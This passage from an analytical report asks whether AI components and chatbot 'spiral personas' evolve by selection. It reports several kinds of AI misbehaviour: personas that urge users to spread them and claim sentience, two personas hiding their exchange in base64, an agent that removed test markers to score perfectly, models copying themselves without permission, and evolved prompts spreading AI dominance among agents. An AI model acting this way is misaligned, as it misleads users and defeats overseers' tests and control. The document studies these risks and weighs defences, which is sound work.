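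Another, simpler explanation for the lack of further evolution is that human authors improved the programs faster than accidental changes did. An accidental improvement had to compete with hundreds of thousands of new programs a year, many written specifically to get past the latest defences. Blind mutation may matter as little for AI components that people and models edit on purpose.

Brittleness offers much less protection against harmful variants of text, because a language model can usually follow a skill file with a misspelled word or a missing sentence, much as Word could run a damaged macro. The record of worms is therefore a better guide to the short programs in some skill files than to the written instructions around them. But the model's tolerance for errors only keeps variants working, and most of the changes it tolerates will make no difference to how often anyone copies the file.

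## Chatbot personas that users carry from one conversation to another

A chatbot *persona* is a character that a language model plays, with a name, a way of speaking and claims about what it is. A user who likes one can save a description of it and paste it into a new conversation or into another company's chatbot. A model can follow a skill file that has lost a sentence, and it can play a persona from an even rougher description. In 2025 chatbots playing some personas began to produce messages that urged users to pass the personas on, and writers have called these personas parasitic more often than any other part of an AI system.

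### Spiral personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) called these "spiral personas" because so many of them talk about "the Spiral", a symbol that seems to stand for self-awareness, growth and unity among AIs. To learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic, she read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. Most cases did not involve psychosis. Typically, a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened". The user and the persona then posted together as a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappeared from the account. By the summer, chatbots were writing almost everything some of these accounts posted, including long exchanges with other people's personas.

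Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. She suspects that an update on March 27 caused it. Many people blamed a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, but that version was released on April 28, too late to explain the rise. An update that let ChatGPT remember past chats also came too late, on April 10, although users say that memory contributed. The vast majority of her cases involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In one of the few exceptions, the user seems to have talked only to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

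Users pass personas on with two kinds of text. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. A *spore* is a fuller description of a particular persona that lets it continue in a new conversation or on a different model. Both are components that spread mainly by chosen copying. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced a spiral persona, even on GPT-5. One reader of her essay reported that a short "personality sigil", condensed from old conversations, had restored the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. The reader had made and used the sigil during what they described as months in an altered mental state, so their account is weak evidence of how closely the copies matched.

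### Who is in the sample

Lopez searched for cases, so her sample cannot show how common they are. She could find only people who post about their chatbots in public. She also identified cases partly by their style, and she calls alchemical symbols a good sign of a spiral persona. She could easily miss a persona that behaved the same way but never used the symbols or mentioned spirals, so the sample would look uniform even if personas varied a great deal.

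Impressions from this kind of reading can also mislead. The 2025 essay calls it "a very consistent development" for a dyad to start a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Lopez says this happens in about 30% of cases.

TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives her estimate of about 10,000 cases in total at one point in 2025 and notes that it is uncertain. ChatGPT then had about 190 million daily users, according to her first essay, so this would be roughly one case for every 19,000 users. That essay also cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so the model would have started many of the cases even if every model were equally prone to the behaviour. But its popularity doesn't explain why cases rose in April, because people had already been using it for almost a year.

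### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers five days later, according to a summary of a *Wired* story, *OpenAI Is Nuking Its 4o Model. China's ChatGPT Fans Aren't OK*. Fortune (2026) reported on February 10 that users were begging OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to retire the model a second time. OpenAI went ahead and shut off access just before Valentine's Day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*.

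All the reports of falling numbers are informal. Lopez noticed activity declining from August 2025, and when she rechecked her list of accounts in December, about half had stopped posting about spirals. In early 2026, a moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about AI risk, guessed that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but had not analysed any data. Another commenter in the same discussion wrote that the end of GPT-4o seemed to have stopped new cases from appearing in large numbers. In August 2026, TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reported that posts had dropped sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February, but that about half of Lopez's original accounts were still active and devoted to the topic.

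Her count is weak evidence about new cases, because she chose accounts that were active, so the number still posting was almost bound to fall over time. Also, half the accounts had already stopped posting by December, when paying customers could still use GPT-4o. The moderator's guess covers new posts, but only in one forum. The sharp fall after February fits the claim that new cases depended on GPT-4o, though a count of new personas per week would be much better evidence than a count of posts.

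Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it available for six more months. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who received messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". However, many of the most vocal campaigners treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, which does not require a spiral persona. Keeping the model available preserved everything it could produce, so spiral personas gained no advantage over its others.

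### What would count as the parasite

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asks what parasitology would predict about spiral personas. Douglas argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of information that can exist in models, in people and in the texts they exchange, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A pattern could therefore spread aggressively and harm users even if every persona it produced were kind to them, so a pleasant persona is not evidence that the pattern behind it is harmless.

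Spiral personas are a better candidate for a selfish component than the skills that carried data-stealing malware. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot is a suffering being has a reason to post its texts, so the belief that harms the user also spreads the persona. The data theft gave nobody a reason to copy the malware skills.

One commenter on Lopez's essay objected that spreading these personas is misguided altruism, not parasitism, because people choose to help a being they think is in trouble. Lopez replied that the users' motives don't affect whether the persona is parasitic. She is right about the definition, since a component can be selfish whatever its users intend. But the commenter has found a gap in the comparison with parasites. People copy these texts because of what they believe about them, so nobody can predict which will spread without studying those beliefs.

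Douglas expects the route of transmission to affect how much harm a pattern does. A pattern that depends on one user's long relationship with a chatbot should become milder, because it lasts only if that user keeps coming back. A pattern that spreads through public posts can do more harm, since its users only have to stay well enough to post. One that spreads through training data can do still more, because the text remains after the user stops posting. If AIs pass a pattern directly to one another, Douglas sees no selection against harm to humans. The experiments on phages and root bacteria give some reason to doubt this account, because the route alone did not determine the harm in them.

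The essay makes four predictions:

1. Distinct strains will appear, each suited to its own route of transmission.
2. Personas will converge on features that help them survive copying, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, while arbitrary features such as spirals will drift or be replaced.
3. If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
4. Harm will split, with many very mild cases, some severe ones and few in between.

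Douglas considers the prediction about strains the easiest to prove wrong. If personas in late 2026 still looked as uniform in behaviour, style and kind of user as before, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas spread by several routes, that would count against the whole comparison with parasites.

### The predictions in late 2026

Recent descriptions of these personas still resemble those from 2025. TechRepublic lists consciousness, hidden knowledge, AI rights, the Spiral and encouragement to spread the word. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, September 2026) gives much the same list. Both rely on The Verge's reporting, so they count as one source, and neither mentions separate strains. Single personas also spread by several routes. CivAI quotes a plan with quotas for posts on X, Reddit and Medium, taken from an exchange between two personas.

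By Douglas's test, this is weak evidence against strong selection. Nobody has measured how much the personas vary, and a journalist who looks for personas that talk about spirals will find them, which could make personas seem more alike than they are. Douglas also warned that strains might take longer to separate if few people were affected. If each round of copying takes two weeks, there have been only about twenty rounds since February, and the population seems to have been shrinking.

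The evidence on convergence is also mixed. Personas were already seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights when Lopez described them in 2025, so finding those features in 2026 doesn't show that selection produced them. The spiral is also still there. Douglas expected it to be less stable, but acknowledged that spirals might help personas spread.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with selection built in. They wrote prompts that gave an AI agent a cause and a drive to spread it. The causes were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AIs, the dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over humans. A language model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, and the researchers scored each version by how well it spread to other agents. In each test, they gave a prompt to one of six agents on a shared coding project and allowed that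 agent only to send messages. Another agent counted as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end.

Themes of consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction role-play kept appearing in the evolved prompts, largely regardless of the cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the themes did not seem strictly necessary for spread, and suggest that models may simply associate them with spreading ideas. The themes resemble the convergence that Douglas predicted, but they may instead reflect a tendency of Kimi K2.5, like a line that a model adds to every skill file it rewrites.

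Nobody has reported subtler personas appearing in response to suppression. After GPT-4o was retired, some users continued their personas on other models, but users had been moving personas between models since 2025. The best-known case of concealment, in which two personas conversed in base64 (a standard code that turns data into letters and digits), also dates from 2025. The prediction that suppression leads to subtler personas is hard to test from outside, because personas that had learned to avoid notice would seem to have become less common. Between AI agents, at least, personas would have to get past a simple defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

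Nobody has the data to say whether harm has split into mild and severe cases, which would require measuring a random sample of users more than once. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Because these people were selected for having been harmed, the figures describe severe cases and cannot show how many cases fall between mild and severe.

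The experiment with coding agents bears on what Douglas expects when AIs pass patterns directly to one another. Harmful causes generally spread less well than benign ones. The prompt for AI dominance converted agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even though no human did the copying, there was some selection against harm to humans, probably because developers had trained these models to reject such goals.

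### One model, many similar personas

Spiral personas may resemble one another because GPT-4o repeatedly produced the same kind of character in unconnected conversations. If so, the personas inherited little from one another, and natural selection had little to act on.

Much of Lopez's own evidence supports this. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which led her to think that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, and that GPT-4o brings up the Spiral with little prompting. Lopez also induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ends in August 2024, before the first wave of spiral posts, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from them.

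Older models wrote similar things. Since 2023, a reader of Lopez's essay had been collecting passages in which models wrote about recursion, the void and their own awareness. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they tend to drift towards mysticism, and one message Anthropic published from such a conversation contains rows of spiral emojis.

Tests with simulated users separate the model's own effect on a conversation from the effect of personas copied from other conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which one language model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting from 30 different prompts. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and showed much less flattery and escalation. No persona could pass between these conversations, so the difference must come from the models.

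According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learning to predict text learns to imitate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs from science fiction. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, but a conversation can still bring out the others. The paper cites research that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to the Assistant, which was present even before the further training. Emotional conversations moved the activity away from it. TechRepublic adds that philosophical talk about the model's identity had the same effect, while coding and writing tasks had much less. Thousands of people who asked GPT-4o about its feelings could therefore have reached the same character separately.

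This account explains why the personas are alike better than it explains why they appeared in April 2025. Something about GPT-4o must have changed for them to appear then. One commenter on Douglas's essay suggests that the cause was training for users' approval, because vaguely spiritual text is common in training data and holds some people's attention very well. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed in the March update. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

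Seeds also leave some room for inheritance. A seed of a few lines can restart a persona because it only has to point to a character the model can already produce. One commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and Douglas makes the same comparison in a footnote. A prion passes on very little information when it spreads, because the other protein could already take that shape. If seeds work this way, rewording one will rarely change the persona, and selection among seeds can make them trigger the persona more reliably but can't change its character much.

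Spores carry more, since they record a persona's name, history and relationships. The coding experiment shows that both processes can happen at once. Agents that began with no interest in whales got the idea of saving them from a message and wrote about it in their memory files, which is inheritance. The talk of resonance appeared in prompts for unrelated causes, so it probably came from the model.

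Later models can also inherit personas through training data, though more slowly. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text saying that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. Manifestos about the Spiral could add a character to later models in the same way, and many of the people who write them hope they will.

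### Data that would settle it

Weekly counts of new personas around the time of GPT-4o's retirement would show roughly how much copying contributed. Suppose that the model produced 100 spiral personas a week by itself, and that the texts from each persona led to *R* new ones the week after. If *R* is below 1, the number of new personas settles at

100 / (1 − *R*)

a week. With an *R* of 0.2 there are 125, of which only 25 come from copying. With an *R* of 0.8 there are 500, of which 400 do. After the model disappears, the weekly number falls to 25, 5 and then 1 in the first case, but only to 400, 320 and 256 in the second. With an *R* above 1, the personas would keep multiplying without GPT-4o.

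The sharp fall that The Verge reported suggests a low *R*, as does Brinsa's remark that many accounts drew little or no engagement. But the retirement probably also lowered *R*, because seeds then had to work on models less prone to the behaviour. The fall therefore doesn't prove that copying was rare before the retirement.

Experiments could separate the two explanations more cleanly.

| Comparison | If the text carries the persona | If the model supplies it |
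|---|---|---|
| The same seed in several models | Similar personas | Personas that differ from model to model |
| Different seeds in one model | Different personas | Similar personas |
| A meaningless made-up word added to a seed | The word appears in later personas and their seeds | The word soon disappears |
| Users who have never seen a spiral text | Few spiral personas | About as many as among other users |

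Researchers have already made comparisons like the first two for an older persona. Sydney was the character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its original instructions leaked. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), twelve models wrote 4,536 fables under three sets of instructions. One set was empty and another was the leaked prompt, so readers can compare a model's default writing with its writing under the prompt. A similar collection for spiral personas would also need to cover many rounds of copying by real users.

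Even with clear inheritance, these personas would be selfish components only if variants that mislead users more leave more copies as a result. Public seeds and spores with dates and known sources could provide some evidence of this, and Lopez has begun to archive spores. OpenAI may be able to answer the simpler question of inheritance by checking its logs to see how many spiral personas first appeared in conversations where the user had pasted in someone else's text.

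## Whether human choice among AI systems is breeding or natural selection

Users copied spiral personas on purpose, and people also choose many of the adapters and skill files they install. Dog breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and most of the dogs they have produced suit people well. If human choice determines which AI components spread, people may reject harmful ones as breeders reject dogs that bite. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether such choice makes AI evolution a kind of breeding. They mostly discuss whole AI systems, and some of their arguments change when people choose components instead.

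### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armed forces will subject AI systems to natural selection, and that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. He expects companies to hand more decisions to AI agents to keep up with their rivals. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often get better results, and other companies will adopt agents like it. Nobody has to want a selfish agent for this to happen. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of the textbook AI Safety Book, also predicts that selfish AI systems will arise by default.

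Competition alone isn't enough for selection to accumulate. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* points out that corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new ones, but that much of a corporation's character comes from its executives, who can't be copied. If a corporation hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, no more than about four generations of selection can add up. This is a good objection to the idea that companies evolve, but it has less force against AI systems and their components, because software can be copied far more accurately than a new firm copies its parent's culture.

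### Breeding and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, many breeds are meek and obedient. Hendrycks wrote in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but they object that his prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

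Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* uses the idea of a *Darwinian space* to describe what Lewontin's conditions leave out. The space is like a graph with several axes, in which each evolving population is a point. The axes include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, how smoothly success changes when a trait changes a little, and how sharply reproductive cells are separated from the rest of the body in members of the population. The clearest cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one corner of this space. Slime moulds are further from that corner because they have no clear division between reproductive and other cells.

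Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important axis for AI, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had described human culture in a similar way. The more intelligent planning directs an evolutionary process, the less Darwinian they consider it. Planning can affect which variants arise and which survive, and they think its effect on survival matters more. A breeder who waits for random mutations but keeps only friendly dogs will still end up with friendly dogs.

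The expense-report file would score high for accurate copying and fairly high for smoothness, since a small edit to its text usually has a small effect. It would score lower for how much its spread depends on its own features, because one popular account can make an ordinary file common. Its position on the foresight axis depends on who copies it and how carefully they choose.

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release. It did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself. A population becomes *feral* when it escapes this control and reproduces by itself.

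A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Breeders made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

### Feral parts in a domesticated system

The result of the control test depends on the kind of copying. A firm that tests three skill files and installs the most accurate one is breeding them. In incidental copying, a person causes the file to reproduce, but nobody selects it. In self-caused copying, the file reproduces without anyone deciding to copy it. By Boudry and Friederich's test, that file is feral, even if a developer fully controls the model that runs it. Pedigree dogs similarly carry transposons that no breeder chose.

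Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about culture. They think that when people pass on an idea without much reflection, as with superstitions, fads and addictions, it is useful to ask how the idea benefits from being copied. The question becomes less useful once people consciously manage their traditions. A user who installs the top-ranked skill without reading it has made a choice, but is closer to passing on an idea without reflection than to consciously managing a tradition.

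Darwin recognised an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which owners keep the animals they like best and so change the breed without meaning to. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, attributes domestication both to deliberate selection and to unintended effects of human activity. Human choice therefore doesn't always involve the foresight that makes Boudry and Friederich's argument reassuring.

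An agent that chooses its own skill files is harder to classify. Boudry and Friederich argue that advanced AI systems could plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even without humans. But an agent's judgement, unlike a dog breeder's, may already be influenced by the components it runs.

### Many breeders and open weights

Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction in their April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, success depends on an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra.

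In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers objections by Müller and colleagues to his work with Friederich. One is that the two assume central control. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can download a model's weights or an agent template, copying and modifying are easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions succeed. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

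Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, often without a plan. He added that because people want different things, they will probably breed AI systems in many directions, which makes it less likely that all the systems will become selfish.

Variety protects people only if their choices differ. If accountants want different layouts, currencies and levels of detail from an expense-report file, their choices will favour different versions. But if nearly all of them start with the most-installed file in the registry, they will all favour whatever raises install counts. Kliukovkin found that adapter downloads were concentrated, which is consistent with many people choosing alike but doesn't show why.

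The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents. Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because agents reproduce largely according to their scores on two coding benchmarks that people wrote. He is right that people set the criteria, but they may not control which traits satisfy them. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers a test relied on, which its operators did not want.

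### Selection after a developer has finished

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions that attack well. These later stages can bring back traits the company removed.

The order matters because each stage works on what the previous one left. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of plain and self-promoting skill files, keeps all the plain ones, and rejects four in five of the self-promoting ones. If each remaining self-promoting file then gets ten times as many copies as a plain one, self-promoting files will make up two thirds of the total.

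Boudry accepts that this can happen but still considers it breeding. He notes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that the harm came from their desire for profit rather than from blind evolution. Breeding is a good description of a component whose author deliberately makes it addictive. It fits less well when a platform's software ranks thousands of files by how long people use them, and nobody at the platform knows which feature keeps people there. The platform has chosen the measure, and users' reactions determine which features do well by it.

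The distinction affects what would reduce the harm. If one author designed the addictive feature, removing that author's files might be enough. If the ranking favours the feature, other authors will probably add it too, even if they intend no harm, and only changing the ranking would remove the selection pressure.

Competition can also favour safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation and survival. Lawsuits over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say competition has this effect when customers care about safety and when regulation and liability laws are strict. AI components meet these conditions less well. Airlines cannot easily hide a crash, but a user may never learn which skill file caused an error, and an anonymous author has little reputation to lose.

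### Traits that breeders can't see

Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeding is a poor guide because breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect human control. Developers will select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which has let humans control other species. The same contrast appears in a figure caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, with a warning that selecting for cognitive capacity may erode control.

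Boudry answered that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. Skill at one task therefore need not reduce control, but a coding agent may influence which software people install, which a chess program cannot do. Müller and colleagues also overstate their contrast, because people selected dogs for meekness, a trait that makes them easier to control, and can do the same with AI.

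People's control over a component depends less on how intelligent it is than on whether they can notice it and stop it. Suppose one version of the expense-report file asks for approval before each payment and another pays without asking. Busy users may prefer the second because it saves time. They would then be selecting directly for less human control, even though each choice was reasonable and the file was no more intelligent than before.

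In July, Müller and colleagues replied to a short commentary that Boudry had published in PNAS. They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and control makes this worse. An adapter that fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

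In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry notes that breeders chose dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But the paper he wrote with Friederich also describes the risk of breeding without this knowledge. Potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties when dormant genes became active again.

A rare failure is also different from a selfish trait. The poison presumably did not help the potatoes spread, and the adapter's dangerous failures wouldn't bring it more users. People who judge components by behaviour can miss harm, but that doesn't explain how harm could help a component spread. Harm is less likely to go unnoticed in prompts and skill files, because people can read them. With adapters and model weights, users can usually judge only behaviour.

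### Whether deception can help a component

Deception could give a harmful trait an advantage. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive behaviour and hidden triggers that persist despite ordinary safety measures make it harder for people to know which systems are safe. In July they added that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, which could help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation.

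Boudry thinks language models seem deceptive only because they continue stories in the style of the people who wrote their training data. He argues that real deception serves an interest, as when a moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread. He says a deployed model gets no such feedback, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. AI companies retrain a model when they find deception, so deceiving people should reduce its success.

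Retraining selects against deception that companies find, but if it removes deception imperfectly, it can favour variants that are harder to detect. Boudry accepts this for AI systems that have gone feral. Some components are a clear exception to his other argument. A skill file with a misleading description gets more installs if people believe the description, so its future copies depend on deceiving them. Like the moth, the file can deceive without intending to.

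Boudry and Friederich also object that explaining selfishness by deception is circular, because an AI that hides its motives to avoid removal must already be selfish. This objection applies to an agent that plans to deceive, but not to the skill file, because an author can write a misleading description by mistake and users can then install the file more often because of it. But Boudry and Friederich also require a Darwinian explanation to show that such a trait builds up over many generations without developers stopping it, and nobody has shown this for skill files.

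### Poodles, sugar beet and flattering files

Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when humans bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient. Boudry replied that people might as well say that poodle genes manipulate humans by making poodles fluffy. He considers such talk redundant, because if people choose poodles for their fluffiness, that preference already explains why fluffy dogs are common.

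Boudry is right about poodles, but the reason doesn't apply to parts that are copied separately. A breeder who likes fluffy fur has to breed the whole dog, so the gene for fluffiness spreads only when the dogs that carry it have more puppies. The genes that make a sugar beet sweet also depend on the success of the whole plant. Neither example contains a part that gains copies while harming its carrier, as the t-haplotype does in mice.

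People can copy a skill file without copying the rest of the system. The host system includes the user, whereas a poodle's owner is not part of the poodle. A feature that exploits the user's taste can therefore harm the host in a way that fluffy fur cannot.

Such a feature works against the whole only if the harm itself brings it more copies. Deleting the feature from some copies, as in the test proposed for the self-promoting line, would show whether it does. The table gives the likely results for four versions of the expense-report file.

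| Feature | Why people choose the file | Effect of removing the feature on the hosts | Selfish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear layout | Reports are easier to read | Reports become harder to read | No |
| A joke on every page | It amuses them | Almost none | No |
| Praise for the user's bookkeeping | It makes them feel competent | Users check their figures more carefully | Yes, if the false confidence is what they like |
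| No check for duplicate receipts | The file finishes sooner | Fewer mistakes reach the accounts | Yes |

The joke is the closest match to the poodle's fur, because it satisfies a taste and does no damage. The missing check is selfish because it makes the file faster only by leaving out useful work. Praise is harder to judge. If users would be just as pleased by a version that praised them and also listed their mistakes, the harm doesn't help the file spread, and a harmless version could replace it. If users prefer the first version because it never mentions mistakes, that omission causes both the harm and the appeal.

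Users' preference for fast files would explain why the version without the check spreads, so Boudry could still call any further explanation redundant. But that preference alone is not enough to predict that accuracy, which those users also wanted, will fall as they switch to faster versions. Predicting that requires asking what a version must do to gain users and what users lose as a result.

Two kinds of case remain difficult. In the first, a person knows exactly how a component harms them and wants it anyway, as many cannabis users do. In the second, one member of the host system gains while another loses, as when a fast file saves an employee time but leaves the firm with bad accounts. A reasonable approach is to judge the component by the job people run the system to do. By that standard, the fast file is harmful even if the employee is happy with it. The standard gives no clear answer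 for a companion chatbot, because people use it to enjoy its company.

### What developers select

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether AI development selects whole systems at all. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, points out that in biological evolution, an organism either survives to reproduce or it doesn't. An animal that fails to look after itself leaves no descendants, so evolution builds self-preservation into everything that lasts. AI developers instead select the ingredients of a system:

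- *Parameters*, the numbers inside a model, which training adjusts to reduce errors.
- *Architectures*, the overall designs of models, which researchers keep if they learn efficiently.
- *Training procedures*, which researchers keep if they reliably produce useful models.
- *Training data*, which developers choose for the behaviour it produces.

Developers judge all of these by how well the resulting model performs its tasks, and they don't aim to keep any particular system in existence. Drexler made a related argument in a 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report, which has a section called "Engineering and biological evolution differ profoundly".

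He adds two differences. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, but even a poor intermediate version of a model provides information that training uses to improve it. Laboratories also share useful ideas freely through papers and code, whereas bats will never acquire the wings that birds evolved.

This is a strong reason not to expect an ordinary AI system to develop an animal's drive to survive, but it applies less to selfish parts. Selfish DNA exists because selection can act on pieces of a genome separately from the organism, so parts of an AI system may be harmful even if developers select them. Genes in an organism share its fate, which makes selection favour genes that suppress selfish elements. If AI systems are temporary combinations of parts that developers keep or replace one at a time, as in Drexler's argument, the parts have less of a shared fate, and this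 safeguard could be weaker or even absent.

Whether this makes selfish parts more likely depends on how people judge each part. Selfish parts are very unlikely to arise within one training run, because training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the model's errors, and a parameter doesn't leave more copies of itself by making the model worse. The same difficulty applies to bturtel's patterns of weights while they stay inside one model.

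Architectures and training procedures move between models, but researchers usually adopt them after measuring how well whole models perform. Researchers will normally drop a procedure that makes models worse. It could still spread if it improved a popular benchmark score while damaging something the benchmark doesn't measure. Developers rarely judge training documents one at a time, so a harmful one can enter many models unnoticed.

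Adapters, prompts and skill files have the most freedom, and users and platforms select them long after the developer has finished. Drexler notes that a single application may now combine dozens of models, each with its own function. If people can replace a part separately, they can also copy it separately. His argument is therefore a reason to think selfish whole systems are less likely, but selfish components remain a problem, mostly where people judge a part by something other than its effect on the whole.

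Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but he does not conclude that AI is safe. He worries about systems that become too good at pleasing people, as social media algorithms did when companies optimised them for engagement. In a footnote he also warns that economic pressure could produce self-preserving behaviour under particular conditions. Flattering skill files are a small example of the first harm, and they could spread without any AI system having a drive to survive.

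### Where breeding ends

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how close today's AI is to escaping human control. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He doubts that the result would be catastrophic. He also objects to Müller and colleagues' use of the precautionary principle, because people who apply it can overlook the harm of doing without a technology, as he believes they did with nuclear power.

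Rana and Singh try to measure the boundary between breeding and natural selection. They would check whether an AI deployment can create new instances, whether it passes on prompts, memories or adapters, whether those can change, what pressures select among them, and what outside tools and services the system can reach. Their list of pressures includes both benchmarks and evasion, so a carefully managed breeding programme could have all five properties. Their proposed limits distinguish breeding from natural selection more clearly, because they would forbid agents to deploy themselves without supervision or acquire cloud computers on their own. Like Boudry and Friederich's test, these limits concern who controls copying.

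Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and adapters. These records would be useful even where humans approve every new AI system, because they could reveal components that had spread without anyone choosing them. For the expense-report file, developers would need to record what caused each copy as well as where it came from. A thousand copies would be evidence of breeding if people had installed the file after testing it, but not if agents had made the copies because the file contained instructions to do so.

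## How strong selection by developers is compared with a component's own spread

Developers and platform operators can delete copies of a component whether people or agents made them. Whether deletion keeps up with copying depends on how often somebody looks for harmful copies, what share of all copies they can reach, how many of the harmful ones they recognise, and how fast the component spreads between checks.

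### Adding removal to the model

Suppose that the number of copies grows by a factor *g* a week, and that a platform removes a share *c* of them every *T* weeks. Over each such period, the number changes by a factor of

*g*ᵀ × (1 − *c*)

and the component persists if this exceeds 1. The share removed combines reach and recognition. A platform that can reach 60% of the copies, and recognises 90% of those it reaches, removes 54%.

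The expense-report file has a mild variant, A, which grows by 4.5% a week, and a conspicuous variant, B, which grows by 20%. The table shows how much of each a platform must remove at each check to make it shrink.

| Time between checks | Variant A (*g* = 1.045) | Variant B (*g* = 1.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | More than 4% | More than 17% |
| 4 weeks | More than 16% | More than 52% |
| 8 weeks | More than 30% | More than 77% |
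| 26 weeks | More than 68% | More than 99% |

Developers can make up for checks that miss most copies by checking more often. Removing a fifth of B's copies every week makes B shrink, while removing three quarters every eight weeks does not.

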